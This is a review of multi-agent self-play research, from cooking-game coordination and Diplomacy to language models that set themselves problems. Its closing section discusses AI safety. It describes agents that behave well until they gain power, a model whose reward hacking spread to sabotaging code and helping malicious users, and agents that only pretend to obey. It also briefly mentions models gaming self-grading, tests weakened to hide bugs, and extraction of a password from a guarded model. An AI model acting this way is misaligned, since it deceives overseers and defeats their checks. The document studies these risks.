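Another option is to train an agent with many different artificial partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) do this with Fictitious Co-Play, a method described in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They train several self-play agents separately and save copies of each during training, so that the partners vary in habits and skill. They then train a new agent to play well with all of them. When paired with unfamiliar people in Overcooked, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

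The method can only prepare an agent for partners that self-play produces. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup. Every agent in the population has learned to make onion soup because it takes fewer moves in that kitchen. The agent trained with them has never met a partner that makes anything else, so it spoils the person's tomato soup.

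Carroll and colleagues wondered in 2019 whether training one agent in arbitrary kitchens would force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The agent trained only with itself, for 3 billion steps. This would take about five hours on one graphics processor at the simulator's top speed of 10 million steps a minute.

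One argument is that cooperative self-play normally stops exploring as soon as it finds a convention that works, because neither partner gains by trying another. In a cooking game, moving the partners to a new kitchen makes their old routine fail, so they have to explore again. In a zero-sum game, the opponent restarts exploration by making old strategies fail.

Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, both designed for single kitchens, scored zero in all 100 new kitchens. They had learned routines such as "go to the third square from the left", whereas Jha and colleagues' agent could still cook. In a study, 80 people played with the agents in two kitchens that were new to this agent but that the others had trained in. It outscored ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play, but E3T scored higher. Still, people rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often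 than any other agent did.

However, training in varied worlds does not always remove private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method coped with goals in new places, but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the places and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

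Earlier attempts to vary both had not worked well. Zhang and colleagues succeeded by also training the agent to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do. They could tell from the agent's internal activity whether its partner was a beginner or an expert. The agent scored highest in a study with 73 people, who also rated it the most adaptable.

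This is real progress since 2019, and it supports XLand's lesson that variety in training matters a great deal. But in all these kitchens the two cooks share the same reward for soup, so they have nothing to bargain over.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, write down their orders, and then all move at once. Promises are not binding, and a player without allies does badly. Brown told Latent Space that he first treated the game like poker and tried to compute an unbeatable strategy. That failed because the agent has to adapt to the people it plays with, which he compared to speaking French when everyone else is speaking it.

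In 2021, researchers at Meta trained an agent purely by self-play for a version of the game without messages. Its strategy proved incompatible with those of agents based on human games. Their remedy was to keep self-play close to a policy τ that imitates people. The agent maximises

E[u(a)] − λ KL(π‖τ), which gives π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(u(a)/λ)

where u(a) is the expected value of action a, and KL measures how far the agent's policy π has moved from τ. Suppose people in some position keep an alliance 90% of the time and break it 10% of the time, and breaking it is worth 1 point more. With λ = 1, the agent breaks it 23% of the time. With λ = 0.25, it does so 86% of the time. A large λ keeps the agent recognisably human, and a small one lets it pursue its own advantage.

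Meta's Cicero (2022) combined this kind of planning with a language model that negotiated in English. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The language model had only 2.7 billion parameters and sometimes generated messages denying that it had written earlier ones, which were still visible in the chat. According to Brown, people assumed the player was tired, drunk or joking.

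Cicero is the best evidence here that a machine can both cooperate and compete with people. It is much weaker evidence that a society of agents can develop on its own, because Cicero learned the conventions that made it a usable ally from human games.

### Language models that bargain

Earlier researchers had tied self-play to human data partly because agents that talk only to each other tend to drift away from human language. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested whether a language model needs that tie. In their game, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each player privately values the items differently. They chat, then submit proposals, and both get nothing if the proposals don't match. If X is the value of a player's own share and Y that of the other's, the player's reward is

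R = X + λY

This λ is different from the one in Diplomacy. At λ = 1 the players are fully cooperative, at λ = 0 their interests partly conflict, and at λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, trained on the conversations that scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. These were the average scores:

| Version | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, best |
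|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly conflicting (maximum 10) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative (maximum 19) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

In the zero-sum version, the model did not improve against GPT-4 and routinely failed to reach agreements with people. The theory might lead you to expect the opposite, but a player who refuses every deal in this version always gets 0, so the model can follow the theory's safe strategy without learning to negotiate.

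The gains elsewhere came mostly from reaching deals more often. In the version where interests partly conflicted, the share of games with people that ended in agreement rose from 13% to 77%. Among games that ended in agreement, scores with people did not rise with further training. Only 49% of the trained model's games with people in that version, and 38% in the cooperative one, ended in a deal that neither side could have improved for itself without hurting the other. Liao and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but had learned little about bargaining.

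The experiment is still encouraging because people could understand the model after ten rounds of self-play. A likely reason is that GPT-3.5 had already learned human conventions from text.

### Social dilemmas and Melting Pot

In a social dilemma, each individual does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if they all do so. In the game Clean Up, for example, players earn reward by eating berries, which stop growing when a nearby river gets dirty. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a player who spends a turn cleaning loses 1 point, but each of the eight players, including the cleaner, gains 0.25 points as a result. Cleaning leaves that player 0.75 points worse off overall, so a selfish player leaves it to others. But if all eight clean, each gains 1 point, compared with nothing if nobody cleans.

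Rewarding every agent for the group's total removes the dilemma, because a turn of cleaning then adds 2 points to the agent's reward and subtracts 1. But Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, found that this often backfires when the agents meet strangers.

Melting Pot contains 21 game worlds and more than 80 tests. Agents can train in a world without limit, but in the test they share it with players they have never met. In some tests, a few newcomers join an established group, to see whether they pick up its customs. In others, a group has to cope with a few unfamiliar visitors. In another test, every player is a copy of the same agent, which exposes agents that rely on someone else to do a particular job.

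The researchers trained three kinds of agent, each in a selfish version and in a version that shared its rewards with the group. On average, the selfish versions did better in the tests. In a stag hunt, for example, two of the reward-sharing agents did about as well as their selfish versions in training, but with unfamiliar players they scored close to what random play would. They had trained only with cooperators, so they had no defence against a player who took advantage of them. Sharing rewards can also make agents lazy, since each is rewarded for the others' work.

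In Clean Up, the exception, only the agents that shared rewards learned to play significantly better than random, because selfish learners never got the river clean. A good member of a society has to cooperate with those who reciprocate and refuse those who don't, and agents did not reliably learn this under either reward. Cooperation in these experiments depended heavily on the reward the designers chose, whereas Sutskever expected it to emerge as the winning strategy.

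### Cooperation as a source of new problems

Social dilemmas may nevertheless be useful to the proposal, because solving one tends to create another. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* describes how this could keep a society learning. A village that shares a pasture can prevent overgrazing by punishing anyone who takes too much. But punishing people is a burden, so each villager would prefer to leave it to the others. The village might hire watchmen, but then someone has to make sure the watchmen do their job. Each solution is a new institution that people with their own interests have to maintain.

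Some experimental evidence supports the first step. In a 2018 experiment by Hughes and colleagues, some agents learned to punish those who took too much from a shared resource, and the group became more cooperative, but no agents took on a dedicated role as watchmen. Competition between groups could also help, because a group whose members cooperate is more likely to beat its rivals.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that such pressures may not generate enough variety. The challenges may simply repeat in cycles, and other animals face them too without having built civilisations. They suggest that humans escaped this cycle through an unusually long cultural memory. A useful invention spreads by copying and supports a larger population. That population has more competition and more inventors, and is less likely to lose a technique when one expert dies.

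### Copying experts and compounding innovation

Agents can learn to copy an expert. In 2023 DeepMind researchers trained agents in a 3D world where they had to visit coloured spheres in an order they did not know. An expert that knew the order sometimes showed the way and sometimes disappeared. The agents learned to follow the expert and to remember the route afterwards. They could also do this with a human expert in worlds they had not seen, although their training used no human data.

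Copying spreads a skill that somebody already has. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) aim for what they call compounding innovation, where using one discovery creates the opportunity for the next. They propose combining several pressures: competition for resources, social relationships in which agents recognise and learn from one another, and groups that organise their members as a body organises its cells. Copying alone could even slow this process, because if inventing takes much more effort than imitating, imitators outcompete inventors and soon have nothing new to imitate.

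Brown has a similar hope. He told Latent Space that people in the Stone Age had the same anatomy as us but could not build a nuclear reactor, and he attributed the difference to thousands of years of cooperation and competition among billions of people. He thinks today's AIs are like cavemen, and that a large enough population of them might build a civilisation of its own. He leads OpenAI's multi-agent team but declined to explain how it was pursuing this.

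Little evidence supports this hope so far. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues state that "contemporary multi-agent algorithms still fail at compounding innovation". Simulated groups typically settle into a stable pattern or a cycle, and then their members stop producing anything new to learn from. Each of the listed pressures has only partly succeeded by itself, and the claim that they would succeed together is a conjecture. The later experiments in Overcooked measure how well an agent fits in with a new partner and have no way for one generation's discoveries to build on another's, so they do not strengthen the evidence.

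Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also think that compounding innovation is possible only outside two-player zero-sum games, because the strongest players in those games eventually run out of new strategies. If they are right, the proposal depends on games in which self-play is not guaranteed to work. A society might keep producing novelty, but without a clear target like the one in Go, there is no assurance that any of it amounts to progress.

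### What people add, and what they cost

Human partners already share working conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. They also have preferences that no efficient agent would invent, such as a dislike of onions, and they help weak partners. Before any self-play, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.7 points in the cooperative bargaining game when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 when paired with people, who told it what to propose.

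Human partners' time is expensive by the standards of reinforcement learning. Liao and colleagues collected 1,175 games from a pool of 60 workers who earned $37.50 each on average, or about $2 a game if all of them took part. Zhang and colleagues paid about $19.46 an hour. At that rate, and assuming five steps a second, hiring human partners for the 3 billion steps that one of their agents needs in the cooking game Overcooked would take 167,000 hours and cost about $3.2 million.

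People therefore cannot be the main training partners for a method that learns this slowly. A small amount of human data can still help a lot, as about eight games per kitchen did for Carroll and colleagues. Human conventions are easiest to get from the enormous amount of text people have already written, which a language model has learned from before its first game.

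## Self-play that starts from a language model

A language model pre-trained to predict mostly human text can try sensible moves in a new game, talk to its partners in a shared language, and make up its own practice problems. Pre-training therefore removes several obstacles that stopped earlier agents. It also makes results harder to interpret, because a model that improves after self-play may have learned something new or may only have become better at using what it already knew.

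### Games between copies

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three small zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker. Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards. Each player puts in one chip, gets one card and may bet one more chip. The higher card wins unless somebody folds.

One network plays both sides. On each turn it reads the state of the game, writes out its reasoning and then gives its move. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Training uses the policy gradient, but first subtracts from each reward the running average of past results for that seat in that game. If the first player at noughts and crosses averages 0.3, a win from that seat counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning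 tests fell from 44% to 40%.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and ran for 400 training steps. Liu and colleagues then gave the model eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge that had nothing to do with the games. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate games played by a larger model:

| Training | Average of eight tests | AMC 2023 mathematics contest |
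|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 42.4 |
| Imitation, Kuhn poker | 37.4 | 48.6 |
| Imitation, all three games | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| Self-play, Kuhn poker | 43.4 | 61.2 |
| Self-play, all three games | 44.5 | 61.6 |

Kuhn poker alone accounts for 9.4 of the 10.5 points gained, although the game has only three cards and requires no algebra. Liu and colleagues think the model learned habits of reasoning from the game and applied them to mathematics. Late in training, it worked through the possible cases one by one in 72% of sampled games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

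The results also depended on the opponent. The model collapsed when trained against random moves. Training against a fixed Google model helped less than self-play. The learner's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5% as it found the opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the learner's win rate against a recent copy of itself stayed close to 50%, as expected from Sutskever's argument about matched opponents.

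Other figures suggest that the games mostly brought out abilities the model already had. A model already trained to reason gained only 1.4 points from the same self-play. The Qwen model was also a very poor player before self-play. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won 17.5% of games of noughts and crosses, while random moves won 24.5%. After self-play it averaged 59.5% across six games, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6%. A three-card game is unlikely to teach a model contest mathematics, but it may teach it to finish a line of reasoning before answering.

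### A proposer, a solver and a Python interpreter

Games need rules that somebody has written. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own exercises and a computer marks them:

1. As proposer, the model looks at a few of its earlier exercises and writes a different one, consisting of a short program p and an input i.
2. Python runs the program twice. If it works, uses no unsafe packages and gives the same output o both times, the exercise is valid.
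3. As solver, the model gets part of the exercise and has to supply the rest. It may have to predict o from p and i, find an input that produces o, or write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs.
4. Python checks the answer, and training updates the model in both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the share s of attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s is 0 or 1

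The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for an exercise that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. It receives nothing for exercises that the solver always or never gets right. Like PAIRED's designer, the proposer does best with a task that the solver can only just manage.

The version trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, though its self-play included no mathematics problems. Its overall average was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human problems, which used 57,000 of them. But Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 37.0 on the mathematics tests, so most of the mathematics gain only matched what ordinary training already achieved.

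"Zero" means that the model trained on no human-written exercises, though it had already learned from human text and code. The gains depended on the starting model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. An initially weaker Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human problems.

### Breaking and repairing real software

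In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that a person who could only interact with a Python interpreter would learn everything about Python but very little of what real software contains. They therefore moved self-play into existing code repositories. One 32-billion-parameter model plays two roles. As the bug-maker, it explores a repository, works out how to run its tests, breaks the code, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As the repairer, it sees those tests and has to make the code pass them.

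Automatic checks reject unsuitable bugs. For example, a bug must make at least some tests fail, and every changed file must contribute to it. When the repairer fails, its faulty repair becomes a new bug for another attempt, much as programmers introduce errors while fixing something else.

The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout the run, it outperformed a version trained on problem descriptions and tests supplied by people. The benchmarks describe problems in English, which the self-play exercises never did, so the skill transferred to a somewhat different task.

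The reward for difficulty mattered very little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the bug-maker only for passing the automatic checks, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy to learn from. The instructions mattered more. When told simply to introduce a bug, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned more when told to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes from the repository's history, so the best curriculum drew on years of human programmers' work.

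Researchers have since applied the design to tasks where something outside the model can check the answer. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search environment to train agents that look for information. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has the model write optimisation problems and code that solves them, and *Explorer-Zero* (2026) splits long tasks into parts that a program can verify separately.

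### Strategies written as programs

A policy network usually changes in small steps, which is why AlphaStar's agents needed human games to learn from. A language model can instead replace a whole strategy at once. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), the model does this by writing each strategy as a program, while its own weights stay fixed.

They tested the idea on Car Tag, in which a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slower, nimbler one. The most elaborate of their three methods keeps an archive of programs for each side:

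1. Two programs from the archives play each other.
2. The language model sees their code, the score and some similar programs, and writes one that is new and interesting.
3. The method compares the new program with its nearest neighbours in the archive. If the model judges it to be different, it goes in. Otherwise it has to beat its nearest neighbour to take its place.

A simpler method keeps only one program per side and tries to improve it. Another collects new programs regardless of how well they play. After writing 250 programs for each side, the model had used a wide range of computer science techniques, including tree search, evolutionary algorithms and Kalman filters, which estimate where a moving object will go next. The best programs matched or beat strong ones written by people.

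Self-play may have contributed little to that quality. As a control, Dharna and colleagues showed the model its previous program but no results and asked for another. This also produced a strong pursuer, and the differences between the methods' best programs were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the model could already write good solutions because pursuit is a textbook problem.

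Feedback made a much larger difference in a less familiar game, where programs tried to get a password out of a guarded language model. All three self-play methods got past six of the seven levels of defence, while the control reliably passed only two. The seventh level combined earlier defences. Self-play had produced many programs that each worked against particular defences, but no method produced one that could handle them all together.

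### What happens without an outside check

A Python interpreter can't check most of what people do in a society. R-Zero, another system from 2025, tries to do without one. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a "challenger" learns to pose problems at the limit of a solver's ability, without any human tasks. Systems of this kind judge answers by signals from the model itself, such as whether its attempts at a problem agree.

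Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much the outside check contributes. They trained a model with four billion parameters to predict the output of programs it had written, and varied two things. A gate could admit only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or it could admit everything. The rewards could come from Python's true output or from the model itself. In the second case, the solver answered each question 16 times, and each answer earned the share of answers that matched it. The model began with an accuracy of about 14% and ended as follows:

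| Source of the rewards | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 71% | 0.2% |
| The model itself | 67% | 0.7% |

Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displayed a number, so even true outputs were useless for training. A model that graded its own work learned to give the same answer every time, which was easier. Within about 200 steps, its answers almost always agreed and were almost all wrong.

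With the gate, self-marking worked nearly as well as marking by Python. The gate evidently does not need the right answer, as long as it ensures that each question has one. But it has to be fairly strict. Accuracy was still 65% when the gate let through a fifth of the faulty programs, but only 0.4% when it let through two fifths.

With the gate, progress was fast for the first 160 steps, slowed while the solver went back over old exercises, and stopped after about 440 steps. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's exercises were entering the pool. Loosening the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

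Even valid exercises can be less varied than they look. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this the "diversity illusion". The questions may be worded differently but need the same reasoning, or the proposer may return to kinds of question it used several rounds earlier. This second pattern is a form of the cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors. A model can also learn to ignore the question. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites a case in which models that rewarded themselves for consistency ended up answering every question with a fixed template.

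### A small prover that outdid a large one

One of the strongest results of 2026 came from a direct attack on these plateaus. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, gave a model with seven billion parameters 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The model had three roles. For each statement that remained unproved, a "conjecturer" wrote a simpler related one. A "solver" made eight attempts at every statement, old or new. A "guide" scored the conjecturer's statements for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward was the product

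R = R_solve × R_guide

where R_solve is 1 − s, as in *Absolute Zero*, but falls to zero for statements that nobody proves and for the easiest 30% of the batch.

After about 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did in four attempts at each. The small model needed 6.3 million attempts, or around 1,900 per statement, so this comparison heavily favors it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same statements is a fairer comparison. Self-play took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which that method was projected to stop improving, and its own projected limit was 7% higher. It also did better than sampling more proofs without training.

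Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Without the guide, the conjecturer wrote statements that were hard but useless. More than 80% of them ended in several alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original statements, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver proved fewer of the original statements even though it had more statements to practise on, but the projected limits on the share it could prove were close, at 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. A conjecturer that never saw the unproved statements helped no more than having no conjecturer at all. One that stopped learning eventually had no useful statements to suggest as the solver improved.

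The solver can also break the loop. One standard training method made the solver so predictable that it proved each statement either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning as well.

Some theory suggests that stalling is avoidable. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. They prove that if the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves randomly from theorem to theorem is enough for the number of proved theorems to grow exponentially. But the number can grow just as fast when the theorems are only long chains of statements joined by "or". Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to discourage this, while Bailey and colleagues relied on the judgment of a language model, the guide. They had to refine the guide's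 instructions by reading and correcting its choices, so its judgment partly reflected their own.

### Does the training create new ability?

The usual way to test this is to give a model many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of doing so within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an untrained model has a 5% chance on each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four:

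| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But it can solve no new problems, and it can no longer solve four that the untrained model could.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found this crossover in models trained with automatically checked rewards. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To check whether the base model was guessing, they read its solutions to the hardest school-level problems. For 24 of the 25 problems it had answered, at least one solution was properly reasoned.

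Later work has found the same thing. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the untrained version of a small model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the problems it examined that the model had got right only after training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on even a single problem can greatly improve a model's mathematics. Since one problem contains almost no new knowledge, the model must already have had the ability.

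Other results give clear evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses a family of programming puzzles, none of which the starting model solved in 128 attempts at each. After training in stages, it solved all of them. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16, though 16 is too few to rule out the base model overtaking it when both get more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* continued training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau and raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which it describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

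Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expanded ability strictly, as solving a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero learned nothing new, because its untrained network could in principle have picked every move of an excellent game. The useful question is whether the base model would succeed within a practical number of attempts, and for the puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* it apparently would not.

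*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new ability only when combined with search, interaction or new information, and otherwise makes existing behaviour more likely. The self-play results fit this fairly well. Kuhn poker supplied almost no information about mathematics, and its benefits look like better use of existing skills. The Lean prover had a checker, thousands of hard statements to prove and a steady supply of intermediate problems, and it kept proving new statements after ordinary training had nearly stopped doing so.

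The question was still unresolved in late 2026. Most of these tests used small open models, and many involved short training on problems written by people, so they are weak evidence about what much longer training does to the largest models.

### Societies of language agents

Other researchers have skipped the training and put language models in a world together. In Generative Agents (2023), a team from Stanford and Google filled a small simulated town with 25 characters run by ChatGPT. Each character kept a written record of what happened to it, looked up the entries that seemed recent, important and relevant, and occasionally wrote down general conclusions. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party, and five of the 12 invited guests came.

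Project Sid (2024), from the start-up Altera, ran up to about a thousand agents in Minecraft. The agents took on roles such as farmer and guard, paid a tax, and changed how much they paid after a vote on the rules. They also spread Pastafarianism, a joke religion that the researchers had given to a few of them. AgentSociety (2025), from Tsinghua University, simulated more than 10,000 agents to study topics such as political polarisation and the effects of a basic income.

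These simulations are the closest yet to the society that Sutskever described in 2018, with language, trade and even a kind of politics. But the agents did not have to invent any of it, because their models were trained on text about parties, taxes and religions, and the researchers supplied the specific ones used. Over time the agents accumulated memories, relationships and local habits. The models' weights never changed, so an agent could become more capable only through the information in its notes. The archive in *Foundation Model Self-Play* is a better example of accumulation, because each program in it had played against others and later programs could build on it.

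Longer conversations may not help. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that language models left to talk to one another drift towards the same few states whatever the topic. For example, Anthropic found in 2025 that pairs of its Claude Opus 4 models with no task usually ended up exchanging thanks and spiritual reflections. People who spend years together also fall into habits, but hunger and outside events keep interrupting them.

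### Sutskever's second thoughts

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why self-play had not visibly worked for language models. Sutskever replied that it had interested him as a way to make models from computing power alone, without data. But he said that agents that compete with each other develop only "a certain set of skills", such as negotiation, conflict and strategy, which he now considered "too narrow".

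He added that self-play had come into use in other forms. These keep the adversary but don't need a self-contained world. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In prover–verifier training, one model writes solutions and another learns to catch the faulty ones. Companies also use language models as judges with an incentive to find mistakes in another model's work.

*SPIRAL* is a weak counterexample to Sutskever's claim that self-play is "too narrow". Training on poker improved a model's mathematics, but the gains nearly disappeared in a model that could already reason. Sutskever may even have overestimated how much self-play teaches about negotiation, since GPT-3.5 mainly learned to reach valid deals when it bargained with itself.

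Proposer-solver self-play is not on Sutskever's list, but it belongs to the same family of methods and has produced the best results here. It has also taught broader skills than direct competition has, because its exercises come from mathematics and software, where there is a great deal to learn. Besides computing power, each of these systems needs a model trained on human text and an external check on its tasks, and the software agents also needed human code. Where no such check exists, a language model can act as the judge, but the agents can then learn to game it.

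Sutskever still saw one use for competition among many agents. He thinks today's models are so alike because they train on the same data, and that agents able to see one another's work would have a reason to try something different. The evidence from Car Tag is discouraging, since the method that relied on competition alone explored fewer kinds of strategy than the two that explicitly asked for new ones. But that method kept only one program per side, so no program had many rivals to differ from.

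## What goals this kind of training would instil

Sutskever now thinks agents that compete with each other learn mainly negotiation, conflict and strategy. If the method worked better than he expects, it would produce a very capable system trained entirely on those skills, and its developers would need to know what it would use them for.

Ngo (2020) argues in *Multi-agent safety* that tasks in open-ended multi-agent environments exist only to develop general skills, so it is unclear what desirable behaviour there would mean. If an agent in a simulated village hoards grain before winter, that could be prudence or greed, and nobody outside the simulation needs the grain. By contrast, a company that trains a chatbot can penalise a false or insulting answer because it knows what a good answer is for. Researchers are developing ways for people to judge systems more capable than themselves, but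 most of these methods assume a task that somebody wants done well.

### Why long training might produce the wrong motives

Drawing on human evolution, Ngo predicted that the interesting abilities would be by-products of the reward. Evolution gave people abstraction, long-term memory and an understanding of other minds, but it selected for almost none of the jobs people do today. People can learn those jobs in a few years. An agent from a simulated society would probably develop in the same way, through a very long period of competition and cooperation followed by brief fine-tuning on real work.

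Over a long period, training reinforces whatever helps the agent collect reward. A liking for high ground might help in a few games and hurt in others. Gathering resources and building coalitions help in almost any game with other players, so training would reinforce them throughout. Ngo expects the agent to end up wanting resources and coalitions for their own sake, much as people enjoy food and status without calculating how many more descendants they will have as a result.

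Suppose developers then fine-tune this agent to run a company and penalise it for taking resources for itself. It could lose its desire for resources, or it could keep the desire and work out that the best way to satisfy it is to behave well until it has more power. Either agent would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas the first requires undoing something that training has reinforced for a very long time.

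This last step is the least well supported. Training adjusts weights in whatever direction improves the reward, and nobody has shown that it can add an extra inference more easily than it can weaken a desire. The agent would also need to understand that it is being trained and care about what happens afterwards.

Some evidence from language models supports Ngo's worry. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real ones where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began doing things nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training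 was effective, so the misbehaviour had persisted partly because the earlier training was too narrow. The model had also learned from human text, including stories about treacherous machines, which agents from a simulated village would not have read.

Ngo's follow-up, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), suggests that competition with other people is a plausible source of human deception, manipulation and desire for power. A system trained only to answer questions might be safer because it would have less use for these traits. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that even without a simulated society, systems trained much like today's models could learn to deceive for reward and pursue goals that people never intended. A simulated society would add a long history of rivalry and remove the human examples that today's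 models learn from.

### Rewarding obedience throughout

If fine-tuning comes too late, developers have to influence the agents' motives earlier, during the long period of self-play. Ngo proposes putting human instructions into the simulated world and giving agents large rewards for obeying them and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions need not resemble anything people want done in reality. They should often conflict with what the agents already want, because an agent told to gather food when it is hungry learns nothing about obedience. They should also come clearly and directly from people. Evolution never made humans care about spreading their genes as such, and Ngo suggests the idea was too abstract for our motivational systems to pick up.

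One commenter on the post pointed out that an automatic check rewards whatever satisfies it. If developers tell the agents to jump and select those that stay off the ground longest, they may get agents that leap off cliffs. Agents could also exploit each other's obedience. If the population obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Agents would therefore learn to distrust any instruction that did not exactly match the usual format, possibly including later instructions from real people.

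Ngo told another commenter that by obedience he meant following the spirit of an instruction. That clarifies the aim but does not answer the objection about the check, because a program that could recognise the spirit of any instruction would need much of the understanding the agents are supposed to acquire. People could judge obedience instead, but a simulated society would need far more of their time than Overcooked, where human partners were already too expensive.

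Another commenter turned Ngo's own argument against the proposal. If agents first learn to want survival and resources, they may then learn that following instructions is a good way to get them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one agent values obedience for itself while another obeys only when it pays:

| Situation | Reward for obeying | Gain from disobeying | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
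| Easy instruction in training | 10 | 2 | Obeys | Obeys |
| Instruction that conflicts with its motives | 10 | 8 | Obeys | Obeys |
| Real job with nobody checking | 0 | 8 | Obeys | Disobeys |

In training, the two agents behave identically and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the first. Harder instructions don't distinguish them either, as long as obeying still earns more reward than disobeying.

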